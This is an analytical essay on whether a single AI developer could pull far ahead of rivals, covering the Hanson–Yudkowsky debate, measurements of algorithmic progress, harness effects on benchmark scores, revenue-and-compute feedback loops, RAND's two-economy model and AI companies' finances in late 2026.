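Yudkowsky's scenario depends on big ideas staying secret, but simple ideas may be the easiest to copy. Anyone who sees a wheeled suitcase can make one. An algorithm is easier to hide because rivals see only what the AI can do. Still, one employee could take it to another company. Byrnes himself thinks that once people know the new design, tens of thousands of groups around the world could probably train a superintelligence. He also expects much of the work leading up to it to come from researchers who publish their papers and code.

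The small amount of work in the final stretch helps followers too. If that stretch takes 30 person-years, a team of ten needs three years, while a rival that learns the idea and assigns 100 people to it might need less than four months. A small team's head start could disappear in that time. To pull away, it would have to keep the idea secret until it had finished or hire many more people.

A leader with one big secret also faces a less predictable outcome than a leader with many small ones. Suppose each secret has a 5% chance of leaking in any month. If the leader's whole advantage is one idea, it has a 46% chance of losing that advantage within a year and a 16% chance of still having it after three. If the advantage consists of 1,000 equally important secrets that leak independently, about 460 will leak in the first year and about 840 within three. The average rate of loss is the same in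 both cases, but only the leader with a single idea has a realistic chance of keeping its whole advantage for three years.

However, small improvements may leak more slowly than big ideas. Hanson doubted that Engelbart's team would have done much better even if Engelbart had travelled forward in time and seen a demonstration of modern software. A demonstration conveys the main ideas but few of the small ones. A rival that watches the leader's AI perform is in much the same position. Distillation is a partial exception, because it can transfer some abilities without revealing how the leader produced them. So a lead made of many small improvements could last longer, though it would also take longer to build.

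How long it takes to build depends on the size of the workforce, and this is the point on which Hanson's objection has weakened most since 2014. He imagined a project with a tiny share of the world's resources. Suppose a much better AI requires improvements to 5,000 modules, and each takes ten person-years. A company with 2,000 researchers would need 25 years. In the earlier examples with a fixed supply of chips, a thousandfold increase in research labour multiplied output by between 2 and 266. The same increase would cut the 25 years to between 12.5 years and about five weeks. If the true figure is near the upper end of that output range, the number of modules is no longer much of an obstacle.

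Rivals could also have automated researchers, and Hanson asked how one project could innovate faster than the whole world. That comparison matters only if the rest of the world shares its work. Suppose a leader has a fifth of the world's research capacity and eight rivals have a tenth each. If the rivals pool or sell their improvements, together they have four times the leader's capacity. If they all keep their work secret, each has to improve the same modules separately, and the leader, with twice the capacity of any of them, could pull away from them all.

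Hanson's objection is therefore still strong against the claim that a small team could overtake the world in a few weeks without a great architectural discovery. How strong it is against a large company with automated researchers depends mostly on how much rivals share, and AI companies already guard their best methods. The architectural view could explain how even a small team might win, but it relies on an idea that nobody has found, and the finder would have to keep it secret long enough to use it.

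A large company might also not need to improve all 5,000 modules. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) observes that the AI industry has moved from seeking general intelligence to the narrower goals of coding and AI research. If those two activities used only 1,000 of the modules, the company could improve them in a fifth of the time needed for all 5,000. Reed also notes that many people expect general superintelligence to follow soon after AI automates AI research. This is reasonable if the same few ideas improve performance on everything. But if every other skill still needs its own improvements, the remaining 4,000 modules would take four times as long as the first 1,000 at the same pace, and the company's lead in AI research would be slow to spread to other work.

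## Where AI advances have come from

AI has changed so much since 2008 that its history is now a test of whether progress comes mostly from a few large ideas or thousands of small ones.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky expected

The debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky began in 2008 included several predictions about ordinary AI research, one of them about Cyc. In that project, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his staff entered common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. They wrote facts as logical relations, such as one linking a person called Bob to the job of engineer, and a separate program drew conclusions from them. Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, a program that improved some of its own rules, and concluded from it that AI learns slowly mainly because it has so little knowledge.

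Hanson found this plausible and admired the size of Cyc's database. He thought serious AI projects would want to import its contents, and that AIs would be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing.

Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI system with a meaningless string and seeing what the system could still do. A chess computer would play exactly as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little counting and some simple logic.

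He expected progress to come from insights about architecture instead. He guessed that about ten were still missing, and that one or two important ones might be enough. He thought computing power mattered much less. By his rough estimate, a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

Hanson expected insights of every size, with far more small ones than large ones. He thought AI's successes mostly came when hardware got cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously.

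### Who was right?

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since the language models that came to dominate the field learned from ordinary text, without its database. In 2008 a reader of Hanson's blog asked whether an AI might skip curated databases and learn directly from Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web, which is close to what happened.

Hanson did better on computing power. Modern deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose creators used graphics chips to train a much larger network than they could have otherwise. Spending on chips has grown enormously since then, and nobody has come close to achieving human-level AI on a 2008 desktop computer.

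He also predicted more accurately how well AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky had doubted that they could do this easily, even if they had the same architecture. Most developers now use one architecture, the transformer, so an improvement that one of them makes for text often helps another with speech or images.

People who have gone back to score the debate agree on little beyond this. One detailed scoring put Hanson slightly ahead, and its readers promptly disputed several of the points. They disagree partly about what the predictions meant. Researchers can sometimes average the weights of two models and get a working model, but usually only if both started from the same partly trained network. Otherwise they generally have to train a new one. So methods spread easily between projects, but the knowledge inside a finished model mostly doesn't, and each side can claim to have been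 right.

Other disagreements depend on events that nobody can rerun. One is whether researchers in 2008 would soon have invented the transformer if they had been sent today's chips, or whether it would have helped them more to receive the scientific papers and buy the chips themselves. Another is what made GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, better than earlier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, credited a hundred or so small improvements. Others attributed most of the gain to computing power and expected a much simpler program to match GPT-4 within a few years. Both could be correct, because engineers may need hundreds of experiments to arrive at a short program.

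Language models also partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky on the question of knowledge. They need an enormous amount of human writing, which fits Hanson's belief that most of our ability comes from accumulated knowledge. But a general architecture absorbed that knowledge without anyone having to enter it by hand, much as Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky has said that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than his position in the debate implied.

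Much of this writing is public, and a project can't get far ahead by reading what its rivals can also read.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. It started with the rules but no records of human games. For each position, its neural network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. The program used these estimates to search ahead, which produced better moves than the network did alone. It then trained the network to predict the outcome of the search, and repeated this cycle over millions of games against itself.

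After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero was better at Go than any human. Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the program was stronger than all earlier versions of AlphaGo, though it had a simpler architecture and used only four of Google's specialised AI chips.

Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero played better without any of it. The program also needed none of the bought-in components that Hanson thought would keep one laboratory from getting far ahead. In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, the reason was Google's chips, DeepMind's skill at using existing ideas, or both. He was also struck by the speed of the gain, which didn't even require an AI that improved its own design.

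Hanson thought one board game was very weak evidence. He had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly, and secretive teams do sometimes make a large advance in one product. He wanted to count the parts of the strongest broad systems to learn whether a strong and *broad* system needs many. A capable system that relies mainly on one simple tool isn't much evidence about those systems.

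Go also suits this method unusually well because its rules are exact, a computer can play a game in moments, and the winner is clear. Drug trials can't be repeated that quickly. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a war game in which players can't see everything their opponent does, started by learning from human games.

DeepMind published its simple design, and about seven months later researchers at Facebook released an open-source Go program based on it. Yudkowsky had good evidence that one idea can replace a great deal of accumulated skill, but much weaker evidence that the idea's owner can keep it from rivals.

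Hanson's complaint about narrowness lost some force when language models arrived. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), thought many of the same points applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had taken a simple, off-the-shelf transformer, added a huge amount of computing power, and beaten all sorts of specialised programs without adapting the model to their tasks. GPT-3 was broader than AlphaGo Zero, but it needed human writing and a great many chips.

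### How much came from one idea

Researchers have tried to replace such impressions with measurements of algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computing power, the gain is tenfold.

Early results suggested steady, gradual progress. In 2013, Katja Grace examined chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes her finding that improvements tended to be incremental and formed "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". She estimated that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. She warned that these estimates were probably optimistic, because people tend to notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

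For language models, an influential later estimate put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They trained small transformers, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much extra computing power the model needed to make up for the loss. Most components reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their benefits also overlapped, so all the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold when the separate gains, including that from the transformer itself, were multiplied.

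That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so the team compared architectures at different sizes. Before the transformer, language researchers often used the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a text one word at a time. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a passage at once. It needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extending the two architectures' performance curves gave a gain of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 and several hundredfold at the scale of 2023.

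A second change followed a similar pattern. Developers have to divide their computing power between a larger model and more training data. A 2020 rule for this split assigned too much to model size, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. The error made little difference to small models but more to large ones.

The gains multiply, so it helps to count them in doublings. The third column below is calculated from the second.

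| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023's scale | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
| Smaller refinements | 2.6 times | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360 times | 11.7 |

By this count, one architectural idea accounted for 72% of the progress, which is much closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Hanson's. But the idea gives the largest gains to teams with the most chips. A team at the smallest scale would have gained a factor of about eight from it, while a large laboratory in 2023 gained a factor of hundreds. So even the largest idea in the record wouldn't have let a team with one desktop computer overtake the world.

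Such a team might not even have recognised it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention whose benefit grows with scale can seem to help only a little in a small experiment, and some inventions might make small models worse. Finding the next transformer could therefore take a lot of computing power as well as a clever researcher.

This result also undermines the argument that smooth progress comes from many small ideas, because one idea can produce the same curve if people apply it with steadily more computing power. The efficiency of today's kind of transformer appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but it stays at twice that of a plain transformer year after year. Whether algorithms appear to improve exponentially therefore depends on the baseline.

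The 72% figure is uncertain, though. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 come from extending the curves far beyond the tested sizes. When the team varied the difference between the curves by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. But a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The team didn't test improvements in training data, and its total falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Many small improvements could account for some of that shortfall, as Hanson would expect.

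### Ideas against chips

If a new method works only at large scale, an AI that invents brilliant methods may have to wait for more chips. Economists usually model capability as the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the computing power used in training, so doubling either doubles capability. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is spare training compute to exploit them. If a project's algorithms already made full use of its chips, improving them further would gain nothing, and its self-improvement loop would stall until it got more hardware. Real AI probably falls somewhere between these two cases.

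Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured more recent progress. No single test covers the whole period, because models soon reach the top of each one. The team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and gave every model a capability C and every test a difficulty D:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise on a given test. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test.

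Ho and colleagues next separated the effect of computing power from other sources of progress. Meta had trained several sizes of each generation of its LLaMA models with the same recipe, so differences within a generation show how much extra computing power helps. The team attributed the remaining growth to better algorithms and data, and found that the computing power needed for a given capability fell about sixfold per year. The range is very wide, from no improvement to 50-fold. Two of the LLaMA generations imply fourfold or fivefold progress and the third implies 20-fold, and the team doesn't know why the third differs so much.

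On their scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3. So better algorithms and chips contributed roughly equally.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, attribute far more of the progress to computing power. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and separated the effects of training compute, improvements shared across the field, each company's own methods, and factors specific to individual models. Computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Shared improvements were worth a factor of 7.5 over the period, while the computing power used to train the best model in the data grew about 5,000-fold.

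There are several reasons to be cautious about the contrast with the transformer result. Nearly everyone was using transformers by late 2022, so the largest idea, the transformer itself, can't appear as a difference between models. If an invention made extra chips more valuable, part of its benefit would be counted as a gain from chips. The comparison of frontier models starts with Meta's Llama 2 70B, although OpenAI had already released the much stronger GPT-4 in the same period, and this weaker starting point makes the growth in computing power look larger. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and relies on outside estimates for some of the largest proprietary models.

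Mertens and colleagues did find substantial company-specific advantages. Microsoft used computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. But these advantages showed up mostly in small models that performed well for their size. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic were too imprecise to rule out the possibility that they had no advantage. Models from the same company also differed greatly. After adjusting for release date and computing power, the most efficient tenth were at least 41 times as efficient as the least efficient tenth. That seems closer to Hanson's view, in which many choices in each project matter and even a good developer doesn't get all of them right.

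Reasoning models are a recent example of a large idea. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of the best models began to grow almost twice as fast around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They are cautious about the date. In tests on artificial data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The turning point they found also came several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Still, reasoning models probably explain why progress over the following year was faster than the earlier trend. Other developers adopted the approach quickly, so it sped up the whole field.

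### One model and its harness

A modern AI system includes a large general model, tools, a memory and a harness. The harness is the software that selects the model's input, stores information the model will need later and carries out the model's actions. Is such a system a single design or an assembly of parts?

ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them, gives a striking answer. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for the same model:

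| Harness | What it carries forward | Score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's earlier reasoning, with long conversations condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

The model's weights were identical, so the better harness alone raised the score by 37 points. It also cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points above its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. On the games and settings where both harnesses succeeded, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

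OpenAI had noticed the same effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations. With OpenAI's harness, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

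These results partly support Hanson, since they show that a part outside the model can matter as much as years of work on the model itself. But the model mattered even more. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, a difference of about 55 points. A harness is unlikely to get such results from a weak model. An AI system is probably best described as one large general component surrounded by a few smaller parts, any of which can severely limit its performance.

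A competitor that reads OpenAI's description of the two harness settings can try them on its own model within days, but it can't reproduce Astra's training from a description of Astra. A lead that comes from the harness should therefore be easier to erase than one that comes from training.

Harnesses also make leads hard to measure. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as TNW did at first, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The same mistake in comparing two companies could make a modest gap look like a runaway lead.

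### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano offers a more general reason to expect gradual progress. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will probably have built one that does it slightly worse. The worse version is easier to build, and if the better one would be very valuable, the worse one is already worth a lot of money. Companies therefore have a strong reason to build and sell it. When a very powerful AI arrives, there will already be many fairly powerful ones.

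Christiano expresses this in terms of economic growth. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Either rate would be extremely fast by historical standards, so his "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's.

AI's history fits the first part of the argument quite well. AlphaGo Zero followed earlier versions of AlphaGo. Researchers had already added attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to older networks before Google's team built a model around it. The transformer's advantage also grew gradually with scale.

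Yudkowsky replies that a slightly worse version may achieve far less, and he thinks the gap between humans and chimpanzees shows this. He expects AI to have a similar threshold. He thinks an AI well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant mathematicians of the twentieth century, would clearly be past it, but he is less confident the further an AI falls below that level. People may also invest little in an approach while it performs badly, so its first success can come as a surprise.

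Christiano answers that such surprises mostly happen where few people are working. They seem less likely in AI now that so much money goes into finding the next improvement, though Byrnes's undiscovered core of intelligence would be an exception.

There is a further difficulty if one wants to use the argument against a runaway lead. The slightly worse version might belong to the same company as the better one. A laboratory could improve its AI in a hundred small steps without selling or publishing any of them, and its rivals would see only a jump. Christiano's argument works best when somebody else owns the previous version or can buy access to it. (Even continuous progress in plain view may end in dominance, as a later section discusses.)

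AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in nearly 40 measures of technological progress, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. For each advance, it estimated how many years of progress at the earlier rate had arrived at once. Ten advances clearly delivered more than a century's worth, including the first nuclear weapons, an early transatlantic telegraph cable and a new class of superconductors. Large jumps therefore happen but are rare, though the study can't be used to estimate their frequency in technology generally, because the researchers deliberately looked for cases where they suspected a jump.

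A century of progress can also be a small improvement if the field moves slowly. A technology that gets 1% better each year improves only 2.7-fold in a century. AI software improves much faster. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, the 77-fold gain from the transformer at 2017's scale amounts to about two and a half years of progress.

By this rough estimate, if a leader found another advance as large as the transformer today, kept it secret, and had enough chips to use it, it could be about two and a half years ahead in software unless its rivals made the same discovery. Google's researchers published the transformer instead of keeping it secret.

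## How revenue and computing power can widen a gap

Once Google had published the transformer, anyone could build one, but the companies with the most chips gained the most from it. Money gives a leading project a second way to pull ahead. Better AI earns more revenue, which the project can spend on more chips and power to build still better AI. This revenue loop can run even if rivals learn all the leader's ideas within weeks, because a rival that has copied an algorithm still has to pay for its own data centres.

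### Dividing effort between software and chips

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* contains a small model of a project that runs both loops. Its capability I depends on software S and hardware H:

I = S^p · H^q

The exponents p and q measure how much each input contributes. (Hoffman calls them α and β, letters that already have other meanings above.) If the project spends a share u of its effort on improving its own software and the rest on paid work to buy hardware, then

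dS/dt = b · I · u

dH/dt = c · I · (1 − u)

Here b is the software improvement that a unit of effort yields, and c is the hardware that a unit of paid work buys. Capability rises fastest when

u = p/(p + q)

If software and hardware matter equally, the project should spend half its effort on each. If software matters three times as much as hardware, the project should spend three quarters of its effort on software.

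The price of hardware doesn't appear in this formula because two effects cancel. Cheaper chips make an hour of paid work more productive, but they also leave the project with more chips, so each additional one adds proportionally less. The project's speed still depends on the wider economy. It increases when chipmakers cut their prices and when the project's customers get richer. Hoffman's example is a new drug, which is worth more in a world where more people can afford it.

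Growth accelerates if p + q is greater than 1, the same threshold as for the growth exponent α. Suppose p and q are both 0.6. A project that sells nothing and has a fixed stock of chips can improve only its software, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If it sells its services and buys chips with the revenue, the exponents add up to 1.2, and the doublings get faster. Revenue can therefore make self-improvement accelerate when it would otherwise slow down.

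A project can also borrow. With equal exponents, it can keep the best split between hardware and software until loans supply half of everything it invests. At that point its AI spends all its effort on software, and further loans can buy only more hardware, because in the model nobody sells algorithmic improvements.

Hoffman's model includes only one project. To see how a gap between two projects changes, suppose a leader has two million chips, a follower has one million, and every software improvement leaks immediately. Suppose also that doubling the chips makes an AI about 1.4 times as capable, and that the follower earns enough in a year to buy another million chips.

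If revenue is proportional to capability, the leader buys 1.4 million chips, and its chip advantage falls from a factor of 2 to 1.7. If customers strongly prefer the best AI, so that revenue rises with the cube of capability, the leader buys 2.8 million and its advantage grows to 2.4. In general, when software leaks freely, the revenue loop widens the ratio only if doubling the chips more than doubles revenue. That could happen in markets where the second-best AI is worth little, such as finding flaws in software before an attacker does. It seems less likely where customers want the cheapest model that can do the job.

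### RAND's model of two economies

The most detailed model of this kind of lead covers whole economies. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a situation in which an early lead in AI reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance.

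It tracks three gaps between the blocs: the quality of their technology (x), how widely they deploy AI (z), and how much hardware they have to run it (h). Each gap is the logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower, and together they determine the gap in income (y). After the head start has faded, the gaps change as follows, with plain letters in place of Sytsma's Greek ones:

dx/dt = f · x + g · min(z, h)

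dz/dt = j · x − k · z − t · max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = m · y − n · h

The first equation contains the self-improvement loop. A technological lead feeds its own growth if f is positive, and shrinks through leaks and imitation if f is negative. The g term represents learning from use, which min(z, h) limits to AI that a bloc has the hardware to run. In the second equation, better technology spreads faster (j), the lead in deployment fades by itself (k), and a shortage of hardware holds deployment back (t). The third equation contains the revenue loop. Higher income pays for more hardware (m), while rivals erode the advantage by building their own (n).

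Sytsma identifies three ways for the income gap to grow without limit:

- The technology gap feeds itself, because f is positive. He calls this an intelligence explosion.
- Deployment improves the technology and better technology spreads deployment, faster than both advantages fade.
- Income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, deployment improves the technology, and better technology raises income.

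The last of these can work even when f is negative. Suppose that advantages in technology and hardware both fade at 20% a year (f = −0.2 and n = 0.2), that hardware is scarce, and that investment responds quickly. The loop then sustains itself if

g · m > 0.2 · (0.2 − m)

Sytsma lets m range from 0.003, roughly the share of world output spent on cloud infrastructure in 2025, to 0.1, which would be a wartime mobilisation. The revenue loop needs a g of only 0.2 at the top of that range but about 13 at the bottom, and Sytsma's range for g stops at 1. With g at 1, m would have to be at least 0.033, which means spending about 3% of world output on AI infrastructure. On these assumptions, the loop needs a far larger commitment than the world was making in 2025.

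### What the 40 to 60% means

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with randomly chosen inputs, and counted those in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years while the gap was still growing. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to reach that ratio. If the leader then put 10% of its income into hardware, it would invest ten times the follower's annual income each year.

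| Leader's head start | Runs reaching the threshold, investment responds quickly | Runs reaching it, investment responds slowly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, rounds these figures to between 40% and 60%. Across all runs, the share is 50.6%. In another 28%, the gap was technically self-reinforcing but hadn't reached a hundredfold, and the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. In the remaining 21%, the blocs converged.

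These shares depend on how often Sytsma's random draws produce a self-reinforcing technological lead, so none of them is the probability that one side will dominate. He draws f evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62.5% of runs should get a positive value. Of the 2,024 runs that reached the threshold, 1,942 had a positive f. About 78% of the runs with a positive f therefore reached the threshold, compared with 5% of the others.

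The same simulations give an overall figure of about 13% for someone who puts the chance that f is positive at one in ten, and about 70% for someone who puts it at nine in ten. The assumption people disagree about most, that f is positive, holds in 96% of the runs that reached the threshold, although the summary claims that decisive dynamics don't require exceptional assumptions.

The upper limit of 0.5 for f is also shaky. Sytsma starts with software that doubles in efficiency every six months, assumes that automation makes this four times faster, counts half of the extra progress, and assumes that a quarter of that remains after leaks to the follower. The result is that x grows by about 0.5 a year. But the model multiplies f by the existing gap, so an f of 0.5 gives this speed only when x equals 1, where the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. At larger values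 of x, it makes the gap grow faster than the calculation supports.

The revenue loop alone took the leader past the threshold in only 80 of the 4,000 runs, and learning from deployment did so in two. These counts probably understate how much money matters, because Sytsma classes every run with a positive f as an intelligence explosion, even if revenue made the gap grow faster. Without an intelligence explosion, the revenue loop typically needed about 14.5 years to produce a hundredfold gap, compared with about ten when technology reinforced itself.

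Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, some of the gaps that otherwise grow without limit would level off, though possibly at a very high ratio. The model also leaves out alliances and most trade between the blocs. Its leader is an economy, which in practice would contain several AI companies, so the simulations can't show whether one company would pull away from the others.

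### Who has the money in late 2026

Anthropic now appears to earn more from AI models than any other company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes that figure from a filing with the US financial regulator. A run rate usually multiplies one month's sales by twelve, so it can mislead when sales are changing quickly.

OpenAI's figures are less certain. In September, press reports put its annualized revenue at about $70 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* reports that the Financial Times then found a figure close to $50 billion in documents for OpenAI's financial backers. An unnamed person told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, supposedly to make it easier to compare with Anthropic's. Anthropic's run rate is about 1.2 times OpenAI's using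 the higher figure, or 1.6 times using the lower one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annualized revenue | $81 billion at the end of October | About $50 billion at the end of September |
| Basis for the revenue figure | Public filing | Press report of investor documents |
| Commitments to buy or lease computing power | $900.9 billion | About $750 billion |

The figure for OpenAI's commitments comes from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter comparison of the two companies. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's revenue hadn't grown two months later, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections.

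Anthropic's accounts show how quickly the revenue loop can strengthen. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that the company earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. A year earlier, each such dollar brought in only about 60 cents, judging from the growth rates in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. So Anthropic went from needing outside money for its chips to covering their cost from sales. (Its reported loss of $104 billion over nine months is mostly a change in the paper value of convertible notes.)

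Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include AI laboratories that train on Claude's answers. Rivals that copy the leader this way also help to pay for its new data centres.

### One rich project or several?

OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, but by the following autumn Anthropic was ahead. This suggests that revenue alone doesn't determine who can afford chips, and it is fairly strong evidence that a large revenue lead wasn't enough to keep a company ahead during this period. However, AI was doing much less of the research then than it might in future.

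AI companies base their chip purchases on expected revenue as well as actual revenue. Anthropic's commitments are nearly 200 times its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. A follower with a convincing plan can raise money long before its sales match the leader's, which weakens the loop between revenue and computing power as a source of lasting advantage. Other rich companies can also compete. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) reports that Meta planned to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares and that SpaceX arranged a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers.

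The revenue loop can also help a project's rivals. Anthropic rents or buys computing power from Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon, among others, and all three develop their own AI models. Part of what customers pay for Claude therefore goes to companies that could use it to compete with Claude. A project that owned its data centres and designed its own chips would keep more of the benefit. Alphabet comes closest to this, but it currently supplies some of its computing power to Anthropic.

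These commitments suggest that computing power is becoming concentrated among a few very rich companies, none of them far ahead of the others. As a group, they could still pull far ahead of everyone else, because a newcomer can copy a published method quickly but will find it much harder to sign a contract for $100 billion worth of chips.

A commitment also isn't a working data centre. Only about half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, and the ratio between the two companies' commitments could differ a good deal from the ratio between the chips they run today.

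### What export controls change

US export controls restrict which advanced chips Chinese developers can buy. They interrupt the revenue loop by making it harder to turn money into hardware, so a Chinese company could have excellent software and plenty of customers and still be unable to expand as fast as its American rivals.

Their effect on a developer's choices depends on whether they make chips expensive or unobtainable. In Hoffman's model, a developer facing chip prices four times as high should divide its effort as before and accept a quarter as much new hardware. If it can't buy more chips at any price, it should put any further effort into software. The Chinese company DeepSeek seems to have been closer to the second situation. In January 2025 its R1 model appeared to match leading American models through greater efficiency and at a fraction of the cost.

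But a developer that trains one excellent model with few chips may not be able to run many copies of it. Similarly, according to Sytsma's summary, efficiency gains may close the gap in capability but leave the gaps in deployment and infrastructure open. Having few chips would matter even more after AI research is automated, because the number of chips would then limit how many AI researchers a developer could run. Controls on frontier capabilities may be "necessary but not sufficient", according to the summary, since China has shown that it can build infrastructure and deploy technology on a very large scale.

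Sytsma also simulated a policy resembling export controls, in which the follower restricts the leader's advanced chips and slows its research and construction once the leader's income reaches five times the follower's. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12% of those with it. These percentages don't measure how well the American controls work, because those restrict the side that is behind. In the model, such controls would widen the hardware gap directly.

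The lag of Chinese models can't reveal the controls' effect either, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time.

### Construction time and investors' patience

Revenue takes much longer to improve AI than better software does. Sytsma uses estimates of 2.5 to 6.5 years to build a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years to build a data centre. Even if each round of investment doubled a small lead, that doubling could take two and a half years. The revenue loop is therefore very unlikely to produce a runaway lead within weeks, though it could steadily enlarge a lead over a decade.

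Electricity can be a separate obstacle. Sytsma notes that the number of chips might limit the training of large models, while energy limits how widely a company can deploy them. A project that spends all its money on chips may have to wait for a grid connection.

Investors could stop the loop sooner than either. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic must pay its suppliers even if its customers leave, which they can do at any time. About $451.6 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030, or a little over $100 billion a year. If these commitments covered all its computing power, Anthropic would need average revenue of roughly $180 billion a year to keep earning $1.70 for each dollar it spends on that power. It has told investors that it aims for revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, but its quarter-over-quarter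 growth has already slowed from 145% to 45%.

Cyprus Mail reports that higher borrowing costs and doubts about debt-funded spending have made investors more cautious. It says some unnamed investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. If investors pulled back from the whole industry, the company with the highest revenue would suffer least, because it could keep buying chips with money from its own sales. Its rivals depend on investors to make up for the revenue they don't yet have.

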